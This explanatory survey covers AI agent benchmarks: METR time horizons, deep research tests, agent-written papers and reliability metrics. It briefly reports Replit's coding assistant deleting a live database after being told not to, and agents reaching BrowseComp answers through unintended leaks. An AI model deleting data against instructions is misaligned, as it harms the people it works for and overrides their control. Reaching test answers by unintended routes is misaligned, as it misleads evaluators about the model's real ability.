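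If the same factor applied to every task, Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes would correspond to 18 to 64 minutes of work by someone who knows the project. It probably doesn't, because many of METR's tasks need little background knowledge. But a manager who takes "five hours" to mean most of an experienced employee's working day will expect too much. METR suggests thinking of a new hire or a freelance contractor instead.

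However, a constant factor would not affect the doubling time. If maintainers were always five times faster, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon would fall from 60 minutes to 12 and Claude Opus 4.5's from 320 to 64. The ratio between the two would still be 5.3, and the horizon would still double every 113 days.

METR's treatment of failed attempts pushes the numbers the other way. On HCAST and RE-Bench, only 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded, and METR calculated task lengths from those alone. When someone gives up after six hours, that is some evidence that the task takes longer than six hours, so excluding the attempt makes the task look shorter. METR excluded failed attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty, which may be true, but nearly half of the attempts is a lot of data to leave out.

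The timings are also noisy. According to METR's analysis, four in five individual timings are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and four in five of the researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. METR had human timings for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, so it relies mostly on estimates for those tasks.

Noise in the estimates of task length probably makes the longest tasks look longer than they are, because tasks whose length was overestimated are more likely to end up at the top of the list. METR roughly estimates that correcting for this could lower the horizons of the best models by about 30%, though it can't rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction. In a simpler check, it capped task lengths at eight hours, which lowered recent horizons by 10% to 15%.

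An error that differs between short and long tasks can also change the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues found an example when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of repairs to open-source software. Its difficulty ratings are annotators' estimates of how long an engineer familiar with the code would need. Over roughly the same period, the horizon doubled about every 70 days on that benchmark and every 143 days on METR's own tasks.

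The annotators underestimated how long the easiest repairs take, at least compared with the times METR's contractors needed. This lowered the time horizons of the weaker, earlier models and made progress look faster.

### Too few hard tasks

The original suite had only 14 tasks that took people between one and four hours. The ranking of the best models depended on these tasks for much of 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was at the bottom of that range and GPT-5 was in the middle. With so few tasks, a model that happens to be good at two or three of them can move up noticeably.

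The January revision of the tasks reduced the uncertainty. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the interval was 4.4 times the estimate with the old tasks and 2.3 times with the new ones. But the METR analysis from March still describes the task collection as the largest source of uncertainty. It has about 230 tasks to cover lengths from one second to more than 20 hours, and none takes longer than 30 hours.

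A few tasks can greatly change a model's measured horizon. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, so a model might have seen them during training. When METR left them out, most models' horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Almost all of this drop came from RE-Bench, which has only a few problems, all public and each counted as an eight-hour task. On one of them, Opus 4.5 failed every attempt and Opus 4.6 passed every attempt. On three others, the success rate rose from 25–50% to at least 86%.

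The gain may be genuine rather than a result of training on the test tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench material. Opus 4.6 also does well on other problems that, like those in RE-Bench, involve making a program faster or better. But a different choice of eight-hour tasks would have given a very different number.

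The test software also affects the estimates. When METR reran its original tasks in January with new software, the estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164 minutes, and GPT-4o's fell from about 9 minutes to 6. Some of the change is chance, since a model can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. But METR found that GPT-4o and OpenAI's o3 scored significantly higher with the old software, probably because the old harness or prompts suited them better.

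### How the fitted curve affects the result

A 50% horizon can be far from the lengths of the tasks that provide most of the evidence for it. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks and METR has little information about longer ones. With β = 1, the formula gives a horizon of 2 × 4 = 8 hours. With β = 0.7, success falls more slowly as tasks get longer, and the horizon is 14.5 hours, even though the two-hour result is the same.

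Failures on easy tasks can increase a model's time horizon. Under the fitted curve, a strong model should succeed almost every time on tasks of a minute or two. When it fails a few of them, the fitted slope, β, becomes shallower, and the curve crosses 50% at a longer task length.

METR demonstrated this with Claude Opus 4.6. When METR changed the data so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, a strictly better result than its actual one, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The same change made little difference for other models, because they had failed enough long tasks to fix the position of the curve.

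METR then tried other curves, including some that allowed for occasional failures on trivial tasks and some that assumed no particular shape. Reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. For Opus 4.6, the highest and lowest estimates differed by a factor of about 1.5.

One of the simplest alternatives best predicted results on tasks that METR had held back. It gives every model the same slope (β), so a few odd failures can't change the slope for one model alone. This is a reason to switch to it. Most of the alternatives would lower the latest horizons, but nearly all the results stayed inside the published intervals. That is only mildly reassuring because the intervals are so wide.

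### Why the slope is firmer than any one value

METR generally answers these objections by saying that the growth rate matters more than any one model's time horizon and is easier to measure. Kwa and colleagues explain that errors tend to shift all the models' horizons in the same direction. For example, tasks that take people the same time can be much easier or harder for AI. If METR happened to pick tasks that are easy for AI, every model's horizon would be too high, so the trend line would be higher but not much steeper.

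The increase is also so large that errors in the human task times have little effect on the estimated doubling time. The horizon grew from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, a factor of 9,600. That is a little over 13 doublings in 2,475 days, or one every 187 days. If people really needed only half as long for the tasks that determine Opus 4.5's horizon, there would be one doubling fewer and the doubling time would be 202 days.

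The starting value makes a similarly modest difference. According to the note for METR, it hardly matters whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or 3 seconds. Those values give doubling times of 163 and 196 days in the two-point calculation, and a line fitted to many models depends even less on its first point.

Later data have also left METR's longer trends almost unchanged. The writer Dror Poleg reports a doubling time of about 188 days for the whole series and 129 days since 2023, based on METR's results file. The file includes 26 models and observations up to April 2026. In January, before the March correction and the addition of several new models, the figures were 197 and 131 days.

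The recent acceleration is more sensitive to measurement error because it covers so few doublings. Halving Claude Opus 4.5's horizon while leaving Claude 3.7 Sonnet's at 60 minutes would lengthen the doubling time between them from 113 days to 193, which is longer than the earlier 174 days. The note credits Tom Cunningham of METR with this concern. Most of the longer tasks have no human timings, so a consistent error in METR's estimates of their length could make progress in 2025 look faster or slower than it was.

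## Deep research and other work sustained over hours

METR's long tasks are nearly all programming. The best-known attempt to give AI hours of other work is the deep research system, an agent that searches many sources over minutes or hours and returns an answer or a report with citations. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity each offer one. Researchers test these systems either with questions that have one checkable answer or by grading whole reports, and the two methods give very different results. On BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are very hard to find, the best scores passed 90% in 2026. On a late-2025 test that grades whole reports, the best system earned about two-thirds of the available marks.

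### How a deep research system works

The survey *Deep Research* (2025) divides the work into planning, developing questions, exploring the web and writing the report. Suppose a town council wants to know whether to replace its diesel buses with electric ones. The system first makes a plan with headings such as purchase price, running costs, charging and government grants. It then turns each heading into search queries, opens the most promising pages and takes notes.

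The system can change its plan based on what it reads. If several towns complain that their buses lost range in winter, it adds a search for cold-weather data, which may lead to a search for heated depots. It repeats this cycle until it has enough material or has used up its budget. Then it writes the report and cites a source for each important claim.

Mistakes can survive this process. If the system copies a bad price from an advertisement into its notes, every later calculation may rely on it, and the final report will cite a real source for it. After hours of reading, the notes may also grow too long for the model's input, and the harness then has to summarise or discard some of the older material.

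### Three different lengths

A claim that an AI "worked for six hours" refers to the system's running time, which is easy to confuse with the number of steps it took or the time a person would need for the same job.

Running time is a poor measure of ability because a better model may finish the same task sooner. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports results on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well models operate ordinary computer programs. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at a simulated time of roughly 40 minutes per task, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes.

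The number of steps depends on the harness and on what its designers count as a step. One agent might open ten pages with a single command, while another might open them one by one. According to Steel.dev, which compiles published benchmark scores, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence allows its research agent AREX-2 up to 1,500 turns per question. We can't use that limit to estimate how long a librarian would need to answer the same question.

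METR's 50% time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, which can be far longer than the agent runs. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents six days to work on research questions that had taken people months.

### GAIA and its short, tedious questions

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) contains 466 questions that are simple to understand but tedious to answer. For one, the system has to find the actual enrolment of a particular clinical trial on acne, as listed on a US government website. A harder one starts from a NASA photograph of two astronauts. The system has to identify the astronaut who appears smaller, find the group he trained with, and determine which member of that group spent the least time in space, excluding those who never flew.

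Each answer is a number, a few words or a short list, and a program compares it with the correct one. The questions have three levels of difficulty, based mainly on how many steps and tools their writers needed to answer them. Level 1 questions take at most about five steps, level 2 questions take between five and ten, and level 3 questions can take any number.

On GAIA, people answered 92% of the questions correctly, and GPT-4 with plugins answered 15%. People took an average of about 6 minutes on the simplest questions and 17 on the most complex, well under an hour, although GAIA is often grouped with tests of long work. It therefore tests whether a system can carry out a chain of small steps without a mistake.

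Scores rose quickly. In *Long Term Memory* (2024), the system Omne scored 40.5% on the questions with secret answers, which ranked first at the time, and 46.1% on the smaller public set. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) tested 23 combinations of model and harness on the public set, and the best scored 64.8%.

That winning run used Claude Opus 4 and cost $666. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 64.2% for $122, with one fewer correct answer out of 165. Another run with Claude Opus 4, in a different harness and without the high reasoning setting, cost $1,686 and scored 57.6%. The answers to the public set are also published, so they may have been in a model's training data, or a model could find them during the test.

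### BrowseComp and the answers that are hard to find

Wei and colleagues at OpenAI released BrowseComp, a much harder test of search, in April 2025. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) explains that it has 1,266 questions on subjects from entertainment to geography, and that its designers wanted answers that are hard to find but short and easy to verify.

The question writers worked backwards from the answer. A writer might start with an obscure novel and ask for "a novel from the 1990s by a former vet, set on an island with no cars, whose main character repairs clocks". Each clue fits many books, but together they should fit only one. Checking a proposed title takes a few minutes, but finding the right one may mean looking through hundreds of books.

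People did badly too, giving up on most of the questions even with two hours for each. The question writers had also checked that ChatGPT, with and without browsing, and an early version of OpenAI's deep research could not answer their questions. GPT-4o with browsing therefore scored close to zero partly because the questions had been filtered against current models, as in some other benchmarks.

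The released version of deep research scored 51.5%, according to Wizwand's *Web Browsing and Navigation on BrowseComp*, a page that collects results from elsewhere. Steel.dev's list and OpenAI's own table continue the series:

| System | Date | BrowseComp score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI deep research | April 2025 | 51.5% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 77.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 83.7% |
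| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 90.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 91.5% |

The share of wrong answers fell from 48.5% to 8.5% in 17 months, halving about every seven months. Most of the drop happened in the first year. Between April and September 2026 the best score in the table rose by only 1.4 points.

In the same OpenAI table, Claude Opus 5 scores 90.8% and GPT-5.6 Sol 90.4%. With 1,266 questions, the margin of error on the difference between two such scores is about 2 points, so the test can barely separate them. It is close to saturation, and some of the remaining errors may come from flawed questions. For example, a question's writer may know that one novel fits the clues but can't check every other novel, so a system may be marked wrong for a different answer that fits just as well.

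These scores depend on how the search is set up as well as on the model. Anthropic's figure for Claude Opus 5 comes from a run with a budget of 10 million tokens, or very roughly 7.5 million words. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 scored 69.0% with one method of removing old material from its input and 78.6% with another, a larger difference than most companies report between one model and the next. Running several agents in parallel also raises scores. Steel.dev lists 88.0% for one agent using Claude Mythos 5 and 93.3% for several, the highest figure on the page.

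Developers reported nearly all of these results themselves. OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many models, ran its own test of Claude Opus 5 in August 2026. Its best setup, which allowed up to 25 rounds of searching, scored 89.0%, with a 95% interval of 86.2% to 91.3%. That roughly matches Anthropic's number, though OpenRouter used a lower effort setting.

Answers can leak on a test that uses the live web, and Anthropic found such cases when it tested Claude Opus 4.6. In a run with several agents, its improved detection software flagged 11 answers that the agents had reached in unintended ways. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions. The agents still got 8 of the 11 right, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. In the run with one agent, Anthropic marked three more such answers as wrong, and the score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%.

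Each correction comes to three questions out of 1,266, far too few to explain a rise of 40 points. But the corrections cover only the leaks that the software could detect. They also don't account for cases where a model learned an answer in training and then searched for a page to confirm it.

### Grading a whole report

Most people who use a deep research system want a longer answer than a single fact such as the title of a novel. The council's question about buses has no single correct answer, and two good reports responding to it might recommend different things.

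To build *DeepResearch Bench*, Du, Xu and colleagues (2025) started with 96,147 questions that people had typed into a chatbot with web search. They kept the 44,019 that needed several rounds of searching and a written analysis, counted how many fell under each subject, and had experienced specialists write 100 tasks in the same proportions, half in English and half in Chinese.

A language model grades the reports. For each task it first writes its own criteria under four headings: comprehensiveness, depth, instruction-following and readability. It decides how much each should count. Then it marks the report alongside a reference report on the same task:

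score = 100 × report's marks ÷ (report's marks + reference's marks)

A report that is as good as the reference scores 50. If the reference gets 8 out of 10, a perfect report scores only 55.6. Du and colleagues chose to compare each report with a reference because a judge that sees one report at a time tends to give everything a high mark.

In their separate citation check, a model extracts each sourced statement, opens the cited page and decides whether the page supports the statement. The check gives the share of citations that support their statements and the average number of such citations per report.

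Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ResearchRubrics*, had people write the criteria instead. Three people worked on each of 101 tasks, producing 2,593 criteria in total. A weight of 4 or 5 marks something a usable answer must contain, smaller positive weights mark useful extras, and negative weights subtract points for errors. The judge decides whether the report meets each criterion fully, partly or not at all.

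Suppose a report on the council's buses faces these four criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Verdict | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares total cost over the life of a bus | +5 | Met | 5 |
| Explains what charging equipment the depot needs | +4 | Partly met | 2 |
| Mentions the loss of range in winter | +2 | Not met | 0 |
| Invents a government grant | −3 | Met | −3 |

The report scores 4 out of a possible 11 points, or 36%. Under strict grading, which gives no credit for partly meeting a criterion, it scores 2 points, or 18%.

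Three commercial systems took both tests in 2025:

| System | DeepResearch Bench | Citations that hold up | Supported citations per report | ResearchRubrics | ResearchRubrics, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 48.9 | 81% | 111 | 67.7% | 61.5% |
| OpenAI deep research | 47.0 | 78% | 41 | 66.4% | 59.7% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 42.3 | 90% | 31 | 56.6% | 48.7% |

The systems rank in the same order on both tests, but the scores mean different things. Gemini's score of 48.9 on DeepResearch Bench means that its reports earned roughly 96% as many marks as the reference reports. Sharma and colleagues therefore misread the scale when they cite scores below 50% as evidence that today's systems have fundamental limits. However, Gemini Deep Research also wrote the references, and a Gemini model judged the reports, so Gemini's first place deserves some suspicion.

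An average Gemini report has 111 supported citations and about 25 unsupported ones, while an average Perplexity report has 31 and about three. Gemini therefore gives readers who check its reports many more sources to use, but also leaves them many more unsupported citations to find. Even a supported citation can back a false statement if the cited page is wrong.

On ResearchRubrics, the systems usually found explicit facts and wrote clearly. Close to half of their failures involved missing unstated needs or failing to combine information from several sources. Winter range is an example of an unstated need, since the council didn't ask about it but anyone who knows buses would mention it. Longer reports tended to score slightly higher, perhaps only because they had room to satisfy more of the criteria.

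Scores fell as tasks needed more dependent steps. Sharma and colleagues go further and claim that performance collapses on tasks that take a person more than 35 minutes. But they don't break down the results by human time, and Gemini scores roughly 70% at most of the difficulty levels they do report. The benchmark also includes no human-written reports, so we can't tell whether a human analyst given a day would score 70% or 95%.

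### How far model judges agree with experts

Du and colleagues recruited more than 70 people with master's degrees to grade reports from four systems on the 50 Chinese tasks. Given two reports on the same task, the model judge preferred the same one as the experts 71.3% of the time, compared with 68.4% agreement among the experts themselves and about 50% expected by chance.

A judge may match experts slightly better than they match each other because it has learned what most of them like and has none of their individual quirks, so the closer match doesn't necessarily make it a better expert. An agreement rate of 71% still leaves plenty of disagreement about single reports. The ranking of whole systems is more reliable because many of those disagreements cancel out over 50 tasks.

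For ResearchRubrics, nine annotators checked the judge's verdicts on 303 reports. Sharma and colleagues measured agreement with macro F1, where 1 means perfect agreement. The score was 0.72 to 0.76 when the judge had to choose between "met" and "not met", and 0.53 to 0.57 when it could also choose "partly met", apparently because people and models apply "partly met" differently.

Agreement depends heavily on how the criteria are worded. It rose by a few points when experts added short examples, but on Gemini's reports it fell from 0.76 to 0.56 when a language model rewrote the criteria at greater length. This is a reason for caution about benchmarks such as DeepResearch Bench, in which a model both writes and applies the criteria.

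*Deep Research of Deep Research* (2026) lists several newer tests, including DeepResearch Bench II, LiveResearchBench and DeepSearchQA. Sharma and colleagues report that the leading systems scored below 74% on LiveResearchBench. A model drafted that test's criteria and people then reviewed them. Sharma and colleagues worry that reviewers tend to accept a draft they wouldn't have written. The score can't extend either of the 2025 series because the tasks and the marking both changed.

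### Why checkable answers improve faster

BrowseComp rewards persistence. Suppose each attempt at a question has a 20% chance of finding the right novel. If the system can recognise the right novel when it sees it, ten independent attempts will find it 1 − 0.8^10 = 89% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes, but more searching clearly helps. This is presumably why running agents in parallel and letting them use millions of tokens raise scores so much.

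Writing ten drafts of the council's report doesn't help in the same way, because someone still has to decide which draft is best, whether the winter data matter more than the grants, and when there is enough evidence to recommend anything. A system without that judgement can work ten times as long and produce a longer report with the same gap.

Training on automatically graded tasks probably widens the difference, because rewards for good reports depend on a judge that disagrees with experts more than a quarter of the time. A forecast that applies BrowseComp's halving time to research in general would therefore be too optimistic.

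The published scores aren't enough to determine how large the difference in pace is. BrowseComp has results on the same questions from 2025 to 2026, but DeepResearch Bench and ResearchRubrics provide only two snapshots from 2025, on different scales, which can't be combined to measure a rate of improvement.

### RE-Bench and the value of more time

RE-Bench, released in November 2024, contains problems that take hours to work on but can still be scored numerically. METR also uses these problems in its time-horizon tests. Agents and human experts can be given the same amount of time on each problem. The agents of 2024 scored higher than the experts when each had two hours, but the experts scored higher with 32 hours in total, which could be spread over several attempts.

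This pattern makes sense because an agent can write and test a dozen small changes while a person is still reading the code. The person then learns which ideas are worth pursuing, while the agents of 2024 gained much less from extra hours. Agents were ahead of human researchers at two hours and behind them at 32, so a comparison at only one of those time limits would have been misleading.

Newer models have probably moved the crossing point, since Claude Opus 4.6 did much better than Claude Opus 4.5 on several of these problems. But METR's pass mark was the average human score after about eight hours, so we can't tell from those results whether humans or models would lead at 32 hours.

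Kirgis and colleagues list similar experiments in which agents beat human experts. In one, by the company Prime Intellect, agents searched for faster ways to train a model about as capable as GPT-2 and reportedly beat the human record. In all of these tasks, the agent tries to improve a number, so it can see after every attempt whether it is making progress.

### Two research papers by agents

Much research has no such number. Kirgis and colleagues wanted to know what agents do with an open question. They took two questions from papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference, but not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the findings. One was about the "personas" that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when a table of data no longer resembles the data a model learned from.

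Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, credit for renting specialised processors, and full web access. It had to produce a paper worthy of a top conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

The reviewers rejected both papers. The paper on personas received 2 out of 6 and the one on tables received 1. David Africa, who reviewed the first, called the experiments and methods "bizarre, and hard to understand". Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the second, objected that the agent had concluded that no useful signal existed after trying a few that failed.

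The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. People stepped in to fix a fault in the harness, extend the deadline by a day and request clearer writing. Before the runs, eleven collaborators had answered a question about this, and nine expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

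The agents' first ideas were reasonable too and resembled those of the original authors. But they tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and dropped them as soon as they got a disappointing result. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent, although they could see the balance and had been told to use it. They had the opposite problem from a weak searcher on BrowseComp, because they had plenty of time left but didn't identify a worthwhile way to use it.

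Both papers also ran onto a tenth page when the limit was nine, which would have got them rejected before review. The paper on personas had no figures in its main text, while the original had 15.

Two papers are a tiny sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written them, had answered the same questions their own way, and had co-written the study that reported the rejections. This could have made them harsher, but it probably doesn't account for scores this low, especially as the faults they described are easy to recognise. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, nearly all the same problems appeared.

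Other AI-written papers have passed peer review. The company Sakana submitted three to a workshop at the ICLR conference in 2025, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. But a developer can easily submit many papers and announce only the successes, and conference review depends partly on chance. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of them.

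During their six days, the agents got good criticism of their drafts from a separate AI reviewer. It raised many of the objections the human reviewers later made and recommended acceptance in none of about fifteen rounds. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of changing the experiments. They also gave too much weight to an outside AI reviewer's favorable reviews of early drafts.

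If AI reviewers can tell good research from bad, developers could use their verdicts as a reward in training, much as they now use questions with known answers. The experiment can't show whether AI reviewers can do this, because both papers were poor and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

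## Whether an agent succeeds every time

Most of the scores so far are averages, giving the share of attempts on which a system succeeds. A user can't tell from them whether an agent that handled a request correctly once will do so again. Reliability is how dependable an agent is at a given success rate: whether it repeats its results, copes with small changes, recognises when it is probably wrong and keeps its mistakes small. It matters less when someone can discard the failures, as with ten searches for one obscure novel, than when the agent usually gets one attempt, as with issuing a customer's refund.

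### At least once or every time

pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. Researchers estimate both from n recorded runs of which c succeeded:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b things from a, and it is zero when b is larger than a.

Suppose an agent attempts a task eight times and succeeds six times. There are 28 ways to pick two of the eight runs. Only one of these pairs consists of two failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 1/28 = 0.96. Fifteen pairs consist of two successes, so pass^2 is 15/28 = 0.54. A company could truthfully advertise either number. (Squaring the success rate of 75% would give 0.56, which is slightly too high because it also counts each successful run as paired with itself.)

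A benchmark's pass^8 score is the chance that an agent succeeds in all eight runs of a task, averaged over all tasks, so it depends on how failures are distributed across tasks. An agent that fails at random on 10% of attempts at every task has a pass^8 of 0.9^8 = 43%. An agent that always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth also succeeds on 90% of attempts, but its pass^8 is 90%.

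Most users would prefer the agent that always fails on the same tasks. If it can't refund orders that someone paid for with a gift card, the company will notice in testing and send those orders to a person. With the random agent, somebody has to check every refund. But the random agent is the better choice when checking is easy and a failed attempt does no harm. A programmer with good automatic tests can run it again, and it will almost certainly fix the bug within a few attempts, whereas the other agent will fail on the same bugs however often it is run.

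### From simulated customers to business records

pass^k comes from Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, which tests customer-service agents (τ is the Greek letter tau). A language model plays the customer. The agent has a set of company rules and tools for reading and changing a database, and it has to work out what the customer wants over several messages. At the end, a program compares the database with the state it should be in. If the rules forbid a change to a cheap ticket and the customer begs for one anyway, the right final state may be an untouched booking.

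In 2024, even leading models such as GPT-4o succeeded on fewer than half of the tasks. In the retail part of the test, the chance of succeeding on a task in all eight runs (pass^8) was below 25%. The first figure covers the whole benchmark and the second only retail, so the difference between them isn't the exact drop from one run to eight.

Errors in the benchmark caused some of the failures. Researchers later found them in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, such as wrong answers in the key or ambiguous instructions, so an agent that fails one of these tasks in all eight trials may still have acted correctly.

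In τ²-bench (2025), a successor to τ-bench, the simulated customer can also act on the shared system. For example, a support agent may have to talk a customer through changing a setting on their own phone. Another successor, *ReliabilityBench* (2026), points out that τ-bench measures only consistency, and also tests agents under changed conditions and with deliberate faults in their tools.

*E-Bench* (2026) tests models from the middle of 2026 as agents on tasks in real software products. It gives credit only when the agent makes exactly the right changes. Moonshot's Kimi-K3 had the best average over three runs, 73.8%. It succeeded at least once on 87.6% of the tasks and all three times on 58.8%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded at least once on 83.0% and all three times on 57.6%. Kimi-K3's lead shrinks from nearly five points to about one when all three runs have to succeed.

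Kimi-K3's failures were partly random. It succeeded all three times on 58.8% of the tasks, never succeeded on 12.4%, and sometimes succeeded on the other 28.8%. If it had had the same 73.8% chance on every task, it would have succeeded all three times on only 40% of them and at least once on 98%. It falls between the two imaginary agents, with some tasks it can't do and a larger group on which the result depends on luck.

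Three runs is a small test for a system that will handle thousands of requests. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) introduces Microsoft's Thinkingbox, which tests agents in conversations with simulated users across a range of business workflows. It checks the final records and also looks for side effects, such as a cancellation nobody requested along with a correct refund. In *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed*, Kundu (2026) describes the goal as twenty successes in a row. An agent with a 90% chance of success per run would achieve this 12% of the time, and it would need a 96.6% chance per run to do so half the time.

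pass^k rises with accuracy as well as with consistency, however. If one model has a higher pass^8 than another, it may be steadier or it may just be better at the tasks.

### The Princeton study

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tried to separate the two. They released a preprint in February 2026 and later published a revised version at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. They looked at how industries such as aviation and nuclear power define reliability, and arrived at four dimensions with twelve metrics:

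| Dimension | What it covers | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Doing the same thing when repeating a task | Outcome; types of action; order of actions; resources used |
| Robustness | Still succeeding when conditions change | Tool faults; changed data formats; reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Having confidence that matches the results | Calibration; discrimination; Brier score |
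| Safety | Avoiding harmful mistakes | Compliance with rules; severity of violations |

They used two benchmarks: the 165 public questions of GAIA and the 26 τ-bench airline tasks that have no known errors. The preprint covers 14 models released over 18 months, counting GPT-5.2 three times because it ran at three reasoning levels. The ICML version covers 15 models over 24 months.

Every agent attempted each task five times. It also received five rewordings of each instruction and worked with tools that failed 20% of the time or returned data in a different format. After finishing, it rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o wrote the rewordings and checked the transcripts for broken rules, so its mistakes affect the results. For example, if GPT-4o changed the meaning of an instruction, an agent could lose points for following the new version.

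Outcome consistency is the closest relative of pass^k:

outcome consistency = (2p − 1)², averaged over tasks

Here p is the share of runs on a task that succeeded. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, because the result never varies. It scores 0.36 if four runs succeed and 0.04 if three do. Of the two imaginary agents with 90% success, the one that always fails the same tasks scores 1, and the one that fails at random scores about 0.71.

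The preprint's formula for outcome consistency wrongly gave zero to every task with mixed results, so four successes out of five counted as no better than a coin toss. Four readers independently noticed the error, and the researchers corrected it. *New Paper*, an essay about the preprint by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, gave a range of 30% to 75% for this metric. The leaderboard of Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which uses the corrected formula and newer models, gives a range of 55% to 87%.

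The most revealing robustness metric measures how well agents handle reworded instructions. It divides accuracy on the reworded instructions by accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. An agent that drops from 80% to 72% when a customer writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription" scores 0.9. Most agents coped well with broken tools and changed formats, but their sensitivity to wording varied a lot, especially on GAIA, where misreading a research question can start an entirely different search. An agent that misreads an airline request still has only a few possible actions.

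The Brier score measures predictability:

Brier score = 1 − the average of (confidence − result)²

The result is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An agent that is 90% confident loses 0.01 when it succeeds and 0.81 when it fails. The score rewards calibration, meaning that the agent succeeds on about 80% of the tasks where it states 80% confidence. It also rewards discrimination, meaning that the agent states higher confidence when it succeeds than when it fails. An agent that says "70%" after every task may be perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence does not help the user choose which results to check.

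The safety score is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of those violations. Low severity counts as 0.25, medium as 0.5 and high as 1. An agent with a medium-severity violation on a tenth of its tasks scores 1 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. On τ-bench, the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds.

Overall reliability is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because the average could be high despite a rare disaster. An agent that deletes a company's database once in a hundred tasks would still score 0.99.

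They also list real incidents, such as Replit's coding assistant deleting a live database after being told not to, and argue that their metrics could have given warning. This is plausible, but they matched the metrics to the incidents afterwards and did not test the systems involved.

### How much each improved

The main finding is that accuracy rose steadily while reliability improved only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic followed much the same pattern.

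causaLens' *What makes AI Agents Reliable?*, a software company's summary of the preprint, gives yearly rates for GAIA: about 0.21 for accuracy and 0.03 for reliability, a ratio of seven to one. Cognizant's *Beyond the agent harness* (2026) also reports a ratio of seven to one, but for the customer-service benchmark. causaLens is more likely to be right, since Rabanser and colleagues found the slower reliability gains on GAIA. Either way, the ratio belongs to one benchmark in the preprint, which still had the faulty consistency formula.

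The tracker's leaderboard gives scores under the corrected formula. Averaging the five least accurate and the five most accurate of its 15 agents gives this comparison:

| Score | Five least accurate | Five most accurate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.33 | 0.77 | 0.44 |
| Consistency | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| Robustness | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Predictability | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
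| Overall reliability | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.12 |
| Safety (separate) | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.08 |

Some differences don't match the columns exactly because the columns are rounded. The groups are based on accuracy, not release date, so the table can't be used to calculate a yearly rate. In the table, about 70% of the difference in overall reliability comes from predictability.

### Do the metrics build in the result?

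Rabanser and colleagues designed their metrics so that higher accuracy wouldn't automatically mean higher reliability. A critic could argue that this design produced their finding that reliability scores didn't rise with accuracy.

This criticism is partly right about robustness. If an agent's accuracy doubles from 40% to 80% but it still loses a tenth of its successes to rewording, its robustness score stays at 0.9. The score also had little room to rise, because even the weakest agents in the table average 0.90.

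Outcome consistency can fall for a while as models improve on hard tasks, even though users would prefer the better model. An agent that never solves a certain task scores 1 on it. If a better model solves the task half the time, the score falls to 0 (or about 0.2 on average with only five runs, because some runs agree by chance). The score returns to 1 only when the model always succeeds.

Predictability has the opposite problem, because accuracy still affects it. An agent that always claims to be 100% confident gets a predictability score, based on the Brier score, equal to its accuracy. If its accuracy improves from 50% to 80%, its predictability rises from 0.5 to 0.8, even though it is no better at noticing its own mistakes. Across the 15 agents on the tracker, accuracy and overall reliability have a correlation of about 0.92. So the researchers removed the effect of accuracy much less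 completely than they intended or the criticism assumes.

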